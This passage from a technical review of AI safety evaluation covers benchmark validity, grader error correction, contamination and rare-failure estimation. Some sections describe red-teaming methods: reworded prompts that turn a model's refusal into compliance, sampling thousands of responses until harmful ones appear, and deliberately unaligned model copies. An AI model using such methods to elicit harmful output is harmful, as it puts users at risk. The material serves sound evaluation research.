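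The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate, which counts a rude remark and a working weapon design as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Another limitation is that benchmarks use measures such as refusal rates and toxicity scores as substitutes for harm to people, and halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Only 38% of the benchmarks base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

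### Checking developers' claims

With each major model, developers publish a system card that describes how they tested the model and how it behaves. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started from these cards instead of a benchmark. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they identified 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias.

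An outsider could test only 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat, six concerned a single component such as a filter, and three could not be settled by any prompt. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, had a relevant prompt for 17 of the 29 testable claims. It also covers the topics of the other 12, but none of the prompts the researchers selected from it tested those claims.

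Moshood and colleagues then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, of which Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93, and used a program to produce 1,836 variants. The program swapped in synonyms, added or deleted adjectives and adverbs, changed "I" to "a person", paraphrased, or named a different social group. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In most of the others, the alteration had removed the harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

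The 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could check in this way. Confirmed failures were rare, though, at about 0.6% of the two models' responses to about 3,400 variants of prompts they had originally refused. A single failure refutes a claim only if the claim is that the model never fails. One of the six claims came from a card's discussion of a particular bias test, but the researchers read it as a general statement about the model. The count of 19 could be too low, because nobody reviewed the responses that the graders had marked as refusals.

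### How far benchmark prompts are from ordinary use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison used the words the texts share, and the other used a neural network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
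|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. By other measures, the two sets are about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow range of prompts and partly overlap, and that using both does not show what deployment looks like.

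Some of this gap is unsurprising, because prompts on any one theme, such as cooking, would resemble each other more than they resembled general conversation. The main limit, which Kaur states, is that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Designers of an adversarial benchmark want it to resemble attacks, so AdvBench could be far from everyday questions and still be close to what attackers send. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The measurements also cover only the text of the prompts, so they do not show whether models fail more or less often on the real queries.

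### Why a clean result does not bound failures in use

Even a small distance would not be enough by itself. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with all those in one other language. An evaluator draws 520 harmful requests from a source in which 1 in 10,000 is in that language. The failure rate on the test distribution, *R*(*Q*), is 0.01%, and the model has a 95% chance of refusing all 520 requests. If it does, the evaluator reports an upper bound of 0.57%, which is correct for *Q*.

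Suppose that a fifth of the harmful requests in real use are in the other language. The failure rate in use, *R*(*P*), is then 20%. If the share were nine tenths, the failure rate would be 90%, but the test results would be the same. Only a linking assumption can rule such cases out.

Several assumptions would repair the argument. The simplest is that no input is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test. Here *c* would have to be 2,000, and multiplying 0.57% by 2,000 gives a bound far above 100%, which is useless.

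A better option is to divide real inputs into categories and assume that, within each tested category, the model fails as often in use as in the test. If *w*ₖ is the share of real inputs in category *k*, *U*ₖ is the upper bound from testing that category, and *w*₀ is the share in categories that nobody tested, then

$$R(P) \le w_0 + \sum_k w_k U_k$$

The formula treats every untested input as a failure. If all 520 requests were in English, the bound is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or 20.5%. This is close to the true 20%, and most of it comes from the untested languages, so the evaluator can see what to test next. The evaluator must know each category's share of inputs and have thought of language as a category. If the bounds for several categories must all hold at once, each needs a stricter confidence level.

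Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation with real data. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of benchmark prompts on self-harm and 80.6% of those on sexual content, so its failure rates differ by a factor of nine. Weighting these rates by how common each topic is in WildChat gives an estimated failure on self-harm in about 1 in 90,000 queries and on sexual content in about 1 in 87, a difference of a factor of about 1,000. The estimate assumes that real messages on a topic are like the benchmark's prompts, but many real messages are probably not requests that a model should refuse. The figures are therefore better for showing the effect of the weights than for predicting harm.

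The evaluator could instead assume that similar prompts have similar chances of failure. If the chance changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between prompts, then *R*(*P*) and *R*(*Q*) differ by at most *L* times the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the test prompts would have to move to turn into the real ones. Measurements like Kaur's would then have a direct use. But nobody knows *L*, and it may be large, since some of the variants that turned a refusal into compliance differed from the original prompt by only a few words.

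### Item response theory

Evaluators often run several benchmarks in the hope of covering more behaviour. Item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists use for human exams, can help to show whether they succeed. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model *m* passes item *j* is

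$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is stronger.

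The information an item gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing it. This is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item that a model passes half the time gives about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating item that it passes 99% of the time. An adaptive test therefore starts with a rough estimate of ability, picks the most informative item for that estimate, updates the estimate after the response and repeats.

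In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a large study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues. It tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard (which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests), about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage fades as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

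Using ten items instead of several hundred reduces the amount of testing by 97% to 99%, so a developer could test a model repeatedly during training. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks, even though many models score near the maximum on them. But the short test only predicts a model's score on the long one, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that this does not show whether either test predicts safety in deployment. A short test is also a poor way to look for rare failures, since ten clean responses alone leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The predicted score is more precise than that only because it also uses data from other models, and a new model with an unusual weakness may not follow their pattern.

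The other reading is that many benchmarks cover the same ground. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation in ability between models:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so averaging results across the suite counts nearly the same tendency more than once. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with both, because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

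Here, "the same ground" means only that the benchmarks distinguish between models in similar ways. The researchers removed items on which every model got the same result, so a weakness shared by all 192 models would not appear in any factor. Two benchmarks could also rank models identically while one tests fraud and the other tests weapons, and a developer who dropped either would stop checking for that harm. The third factor is also open to doubt, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC may be similar partly due to their scoring. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching, a search for set phrases.

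A single benchmark can also measure several things. Stewart and colleagues analysed HarmBench results for 81 models and found that one ability could not explain them well. A model's tendency to refuse direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its tendency to refuse requests inside a scenario, but only at 0.45 with its results on copyright. They suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. Their findings conflict less with the Institute's study than they seem to, because the Institute used 296 HarmBench items rather than 398, apparently leaving out copyright. When Stewart and colleagues also removed the copyright items, a second ability still improved the predictions, but only slightly.

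### Public items and training towards them

Most benchmarks are public, so their items can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then do well on those items without doing equally well on new ones of the same kind. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model on 200 public science test questions, and the small model outranked GPT-4o mini, a far more capable model, on those questions. GPT-4o mini ranked higher when both were tested on 100 new questions.

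Leading models also show signs of contamination, meaning that benchmark questions were in their training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess missing parts of multiple-choice questions. All three succeeded much more often on existing public benchmarks than on newly written questions.

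Developers can delete exact copies of test items from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic data can still carry the same information. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), detection methods that look for matching text become less reliable when the wording changes, and no method can certify that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

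Some evidence suggests that public safety benchmarks overstate performance on new prompts, but it is hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters meant to block harmful requests. The best one was right on 91.0% of public prompts but only 33.8% of new ones. But there were only 145 new prompts, and they were of different and probably harder kinds. Deniz and colleagues tested models on public safety tests and on newly generated prompts, which they had selected partly for difficulty. Five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, scored at least 93% on the public tests and below 70% on the new prompts, but GPT-5 did slightly better on the new prompts.

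Deniz and colleagues instead attribute much of the mismatch to the mix of tests in the public score, which averaged seven tests of whether models refuse with two of whether their output contains harmful language. Model rankings based on this average had almost no correlation with rankings on new prompts (−0.02), while rankings based on the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67.

Training towards a safety benchmark can also be legitimate, because developers want models to refuse its requests, as long as the refusals extend to other requests. The altered SORRY-Bench prompts are mildly reassuring on that point. Moshood and colleagues confirmed a failure in only 11 of the 167 model-prompt pairs in which the model had refused the original, so the two models were mostly not relying on exact wording. But the variants stayed close to the originals, and a model trained on paraphrases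 might handle them just as well.

Designers could separate contamination from difficulty by writing twice as many prompts as they need, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. Because the split is random, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it or on something close to it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such private sets under controlled access. They would still need to replace the prompts periodically, since testing a model on a developer's own servers reveals the prompts to that developer.

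## How grading errors change a measured failure rate

The upper bound of 0.57% for 520 clean responses assumes that the grader would have caught any failure among them. The grader is often another language model, and its verdict is a proxy for the evaluator's intended criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues compare that criterion to an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Evaluators want the failure rate by that criterion, but they measure how often the grader reports a failure.

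Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Its sensitivity, *S*ₑ, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, *S*ₚ, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, correct flags make up *p* × *S*ₑ of all responses, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − *S*ₚ). The observed rate *q* is their sum:

$$q = p\,S_e + (1-p)(1-S_p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

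$$p = \frac{q + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the failure rate measured by a model grader for the grader's errors. The corrected rate is (measured rate − f) / (d − f), where d is the share of real failures the grader flags and f is the share of acceptable responses it flags. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often, whose verdicts therefore carry no information.

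### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 responses there are 100 failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 acceptable responses, or 999. The measured rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are real failures. Moshood and colleagues found a similar proportion when human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 cases that automated graders had flagged.

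The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, which is 0.1%, the true rate. But the evaluator has to know the specificity almost exactly. An evaluator who believed it was 99.1% would get 0.21%, and one who believed it was 98.9% would get a negative failure rate. This is a problem for any low published rate. If the grader passed only 99.2% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would still score 0.8%, which is Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

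### Missed failures in a clean run

When the grader flags nothing, there are no false alarms, but it may have missed failures. The observed rate is at least *p* × *S*ₑ whatever the specificity, so the evaluator can divide the upper bound on the observed rate by the sensitivity to get an upper bound on the true failure rate *p*. If the sensitivity is 60%, the bound for 520 responses without a flag rises from 0.57% to about 0.96%.

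The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help when the grader flags nothing, because it then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which a model grader flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grader's sensitivity to the kinds of defect that reviewers found was about 20%. At that sensitivity, the upper bound on the failure rate for 520 unflagged responses would be 2.9%.

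### How often model graders are wrong

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight graders to the same responses. They ran an automated attack on two older Llama models with all 520 AdvBench requests, and one researcher labelled the 1,040 responses, finding 48 harmful. Their counts of misses and false alarms give these rates for five of the graders:

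| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 97.3% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 98.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99.4% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria | 81% | 99.2% | 83% |

The sensitivities are rough estimates because they are based on only 48 failures. The 95% interval for the HarmBench classifier runs from about 41% to 71%. The last column depends on how common failures are. About 5% of these responses were harmful. If the rate had been 0.1%, more than 80% of each grader's flags would have been false alarms.

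*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds much worse grading, based on 6,642 human labels. People judged only 22% of the responses harmful, although an automated grader had flagged all of them. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. These cases were difficult because the study excluded everything the first grader had passed, including plain refusals, which are easy to grade. In Wan and colleagues' data, by comparison, all eight graders passed 918 of the 1,040 responses. The near-chance result therefore describes how well graders distinguish harmful responses from wrongly flagged ones, not their accuracy over a whole test.

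Specificity can be far worse on other material. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model graders on conversations with AI companions and found that the graders flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%.

Newer graders still have some errors in common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), human annotators found ten harmful responses that a safety grader had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one in both cases. This suggests that a second grader may add little protection against the first grader's confident mistakes. It doesn't show that either model's sensitivity is 10%, because the sample included only harmful responses that another grader had already missed. Among responses on which the first grader was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful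 ones but also flagged 26% of the harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found types of request on which graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

Some graders also give no verdict on some responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, reports that one grader's safety filter blocked verdicts more often on violations than on other responses. An evaluator who drops the blocked cases will underestimate the failure rate.

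### Checking a grader against human labels

Evaluators can measure these errors by having people label some of the responses and comparing those labels with the grader's verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends doing this on a representative sample. Anthropic advises evaluators to report how well the grader agrees with expert labels, to consider grading with a different model from the one under test, and to read some transcripts themselves.

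The labelled set is itself a sample, so the final interval has to include its uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this variance for the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}}{(S_e+S_p-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses the grader scored, *m*₀ the number of labelled acceptable responses and *m*₁ the number of labelled failures. In the earlier example, suppose the grader scored 100,000 responses and people labelled 1,000 acceptable ones and 20 failures. The corrected estimate is 0.1%, but its 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.8%. Almost all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so scoring another million responses with the grader would hardly narrow it.

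An evaluator can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to compare reviews of scientific papers, randomly redrew the papers and both of the model's error rates 10,000 times. It applied the correction each time and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity when failures are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains about one failure. The evaluator can collect failures from elsewhere, such as red-teaming, but a grader may catch blatant ones more easily than the subtle ones that occur in ordinary use. Having fewer known failures to test the grader on also makes its sensitivity less certain, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate. For 520 responses with no flagged failures, that bound is about 1.4% if the grader caught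 60 of 100 known failures and about 2.7% if it caught 6 of 10.

People can also check every flag and a random sample of the responses that the grader passed. In the example, they would find 90 real failures among the 1,089 flags. If they found none in 3,000 unflagged responses, the rule of three would put the failure rate among all unflagged responses below 0.1%. The overall rate would be between 0.09% and about 0.19%, and the grader's sensitivity between 48% and 100%. This takes 4,089 human labels. Labelling that many random responses without a grader would typically find four failures and give an upper bound of about 0.22%, so the grader mainly helps by finding the failures that establish the lower limit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for flagged responses, which left the first grader's sensitivity unknown.

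*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. The method adjusts the limit for the grader's estimated errors, and the paper derives a condition under which this beats using the human labels alone. For a true rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.2%, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.95%. At 99% specificity, estimating the grader's false-alarm rate adds more noise than estimating the model's failure rate directly. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations become less precise when failures are rare, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

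### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, combines the two sets of verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the failure rate people found in the labelled subset, then adds the grader's flag rate on the full set minus its flag rate on that subset. Suppose people find failures in 2% of 500 labelled responses, and the grader flags 4% of those 500 but only 3% of all 10,000. The subset seems to contain more than its share of failures, so the estimate falls to 2% + (3% − 4%), or 1%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the grader is less informative.

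Feng and colleagues compared prediction-powered inference with their own method on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. It was usually better than their method at recognising models that met the limit. Neither did as well as an ideal test that used the grader's exact error rates.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled subset has a different mix of responses from the test, while the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026) finds in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that those error rates can change a great deal from one model to another. PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, was steadier in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs human labels for every model.

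### Comparing models with the same grader

A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same grader scores both, because the grader may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which both models have a true failure rate of 50% and the grader correctly grades 80% of each model's responses. On the first model, the grader has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%, so the measured failure rate is 46%. On the second, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70%, so the measured rate is 60%. They also cite a study in which two graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack.

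Wan and colleagues found the same problem with the two Llama models. Their labeller judged 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's harmful, which is no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, because it caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 failures but only 10 of Llama-3's 26. Most of the Llama-3 failures it missed were fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama-3's refusals to help with bombs and other weapons. A researcher could therefore conclude that either model was safer, depending on which classifier they used.

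Applying the same correction to both models can widen a false gap between them. If the evaluator pools both models' labels to estimate a single sensitivity and specificity for the HarmBench classifier, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives failure rates of 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, which almost doubles the false gap. Fiedler shows a similar effect on biology exam questions, where the weaker model came out ahead with high confidence after a shared correction.

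Grading errors can also differ between two versions of one system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and a person checked the grader on 855 pairs of responses. The grader wrongly flagged as unsafe 35 of 772 safe responses without memory and 112 of 678 with it. By the grader's count, memory raised the unsafe rate by 20 percentage points, from 13% to 34%. By the human count, memory still raised the rate, but by 11 points, from 10% to 21%, which is just over half the increase the grader measured.

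### Disagreement about what counts as harm

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three reasons labels differ. Annotators may make a mistake, such as rating the prompt instead of the response. The policy may be ambiguous, for instance about a response that declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer. Or annotators may hold different values, for example about sexual content. More labels and better training reduce mistakes, but they don't settle what an ambiguous policy means or whose values should count.

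Researchers often don't say what they count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Even careful definitions can conflict. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were judging whether the model had complied. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excludes an obvious joke. The cutoff on a rating scale also changes the failure rate. Using the same ratings from one grader, they measured a failure rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only the highest score.

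*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI responses about mental health were appropriate. If an evaluator corrects a grader to match one psychiatrist's judgments, the result estimates the failure rate by that psychiatrist's standard, and another psychiatrist's standard might give a different rate.

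*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose between "yes" and "no". This helps to separate doubtful cases from careless ratings. It also changes which grader looks best. In the paper's study of toxic comments, the grader chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's method.

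The evaluator still has to decide how to count the doubtful cases. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, labels them "disputed" and calculates unsafe rates from the remaining responses. That keeps the disagreement visible, but the rate no longer covers the whole test. Suppose annotators agree that 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful and disagree about another 30. Leaving out the disputed ones gives a failure rate of 1.03%. Counting them all as acceptable gives 1%, and counting them all as harmful gives 4%.

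## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that fails on one query in a million, and answers a million queries a day, will fail once a day on average and has about a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the same model would fail about 2,500 times a day. Because models are used at such scale, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

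A benchmark that takes one response to each of 520 prompts has about a 0.05% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million responses. An evaluator would need about 100 such failures, and so about 100 million responses, to measure that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from far fewer responses.

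### Repeating a prompt 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that went from 1.6% to 74.0% with repeated tries. The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a public set, and used no tricks to get around refusals. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response, first with a single response to each request at the model's most predictable setting, then with 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each.

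| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew at least one response graded harmful in 10,000 tries, not the rate of harmful responses. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing one, and it then counts as much as a request that always does. The column is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable responses, about 63% of requests would be counted even if the model never failed. The grader here was probably better than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms fell evenly across requests, a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more than the 17.9% in the table.

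### Importance sampling

To estimate each request's elicitation probability with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that is more likely to fail and samples responses from the copy. The grader judges them as usual. For each failure, the evaluator divides the probability that the original model would give that response by the probability that the copy would. This likelihood ratio is the failure's weight. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of responses:

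$$\hat e(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(x,y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_i\mid x)},\qquad y_i\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here *k* is the number of responses and π̃ is the altered copy. As before, *x* is the prompt, π is the original model and *h* is the grader's verdict. The weights correct for the alteration, so if the copy produces a certain failure 5,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

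Suppose the original model can fail on a prompt by giving response A, with probability 2 in 100,000, or response B, with probability 8 in 100,000. The elicitation probability is then 1 in 10,000. The copy gives A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time. Dividing each response's probability under the original model by its probability under the copy gives both failures a weight of 0.0002. About 50 of every 100 responses from the copy are failures, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.0001, the correct value. The number of failures varies by about 5 from run to run, so the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Without the copy, the evaluator would need about a million responses for the same precision, and 100 responses would contain no failure 99% of the time.

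The copy must give some probability to every failure that the original model can produce, a condition called shared support. If the copy never gave response B, the estimate would settle at 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, however many responses the evaluator sampled. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing some of the original's probabilities into the copy.

### How a poor copy misses failures

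Even with shared support, the estimate can be far off. Suppose the copy gives A 50% of the time but B only once in 100,000, so that B's weight is now 8. In 999 of every 1,000 runs of 100 responses, B does not appear, and the estimate is about 2 in 100,000, with an apparent standard error of 10% of that value. In the remaining run, B appears once and the estimate is about 8%, which is 800 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, since its average over all runs is correct, but an evaluator who makes only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is five times too low, with no sign of the error.

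Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{e(x)}\right)^2=\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the true elicitation probability and *r* is the copy's own failure rate. χ² measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if the copy multiplies them all by the same factor. In the first example, *r* is 0.5 and χ² is zero, which gives the standard error of 10%. In the second, *r* is almost the same but χ² is about 32,000, so the true standard error is about 2,500%.

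An evaluator cannot reliably measure χ² from the responses, because the copy hardly ever produces the failures that add most to it. Yang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator cannot use well-behaved weights to certify that the copy covers failures nobody has observed. Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the original model gives each token a probability only 2% higher than the copy does, a 500-token response has a weight of about 20,000.

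### Tests of importance sampling

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000, they needed 500. The evidence is weaker at such low probabilities because 10,000 direct responses would contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found none.

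The saving let the researchers test the effect of wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. Some rewrites changed the estimated probability of harm by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but the researchers did check the riskier rewrites. They sampled 100 responses from this model to each of 100 requests. At least one response was harmful for 11% of the requests in their original wording and for 61% in their riskiest rewrite. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

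Liu and colleagues had less success when they applied Angell's method to a small story-writing model. They estimated the probability that it would continue a children's story in a toxic way, which was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 responses per run, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of responses would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so importance sampling was slightly worse. The average estimate was 35% above the reference value, but this is weak evidence of bias, because the reference came from only about 13 failures in a million responses.

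They also tried the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. For the first two, the altered copy failed no more often than the original model, so these results show how the method performs with a poor copy. The method might have been more accurate with the copies Angell and colleagues selected for their own tests.

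Changing the definition of failure after sampling can also spoil an estimate. Liu and colleagues first counted only very toxic stories, and their estimate was within 3% of the reference. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same responses, the estimate was 58% too low, because the copy had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. An evaluator who revises a safety policy may therefore have to make a new copy and sample again.

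### Forecasting the worst prompt

Importance sampling estimates the risk from a prompt that the evaluator already has. Once deployed, a model will receive many prompts that nobody tested, and some may be much more likely to make it fail. Forecasting this risk began with a method that Jones and colleagues introduced in February 2025. It uses a small sample of queries to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to make the model fail.

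They convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with *p*. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.9 for 1 in 1,000, −0.8 for 1 in 10 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. The method then takes the ten largest scores in the sample and notes what share of the queries scored at least that high. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

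$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

*S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. The forecast for the worst of *n* queries is ψₙ, the score at which the line reaches a share of 1 in *n*. Inverting the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose an evaluator tests 900 queries, the line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 for the worst of them, and the score on the line rises by 0.3 with each tenfold increase in queries. The score is then −1.93 at 900 queries, −1.63 at 9,000 and −1.33 at 90,000. By converting these scores back to probabilities, the evaluator can forecast, without having seen any failures, that the model would fail on the worst of 9,000 queries about 0.6% of the time and on the worst of 90,000 about 2.3% of the time.

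The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows a distribution from one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is nearly straight far enough into the tail. They offer a rationale, but the main support for this assumption is that it worked in their tests.

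### How accurate the forecasts were

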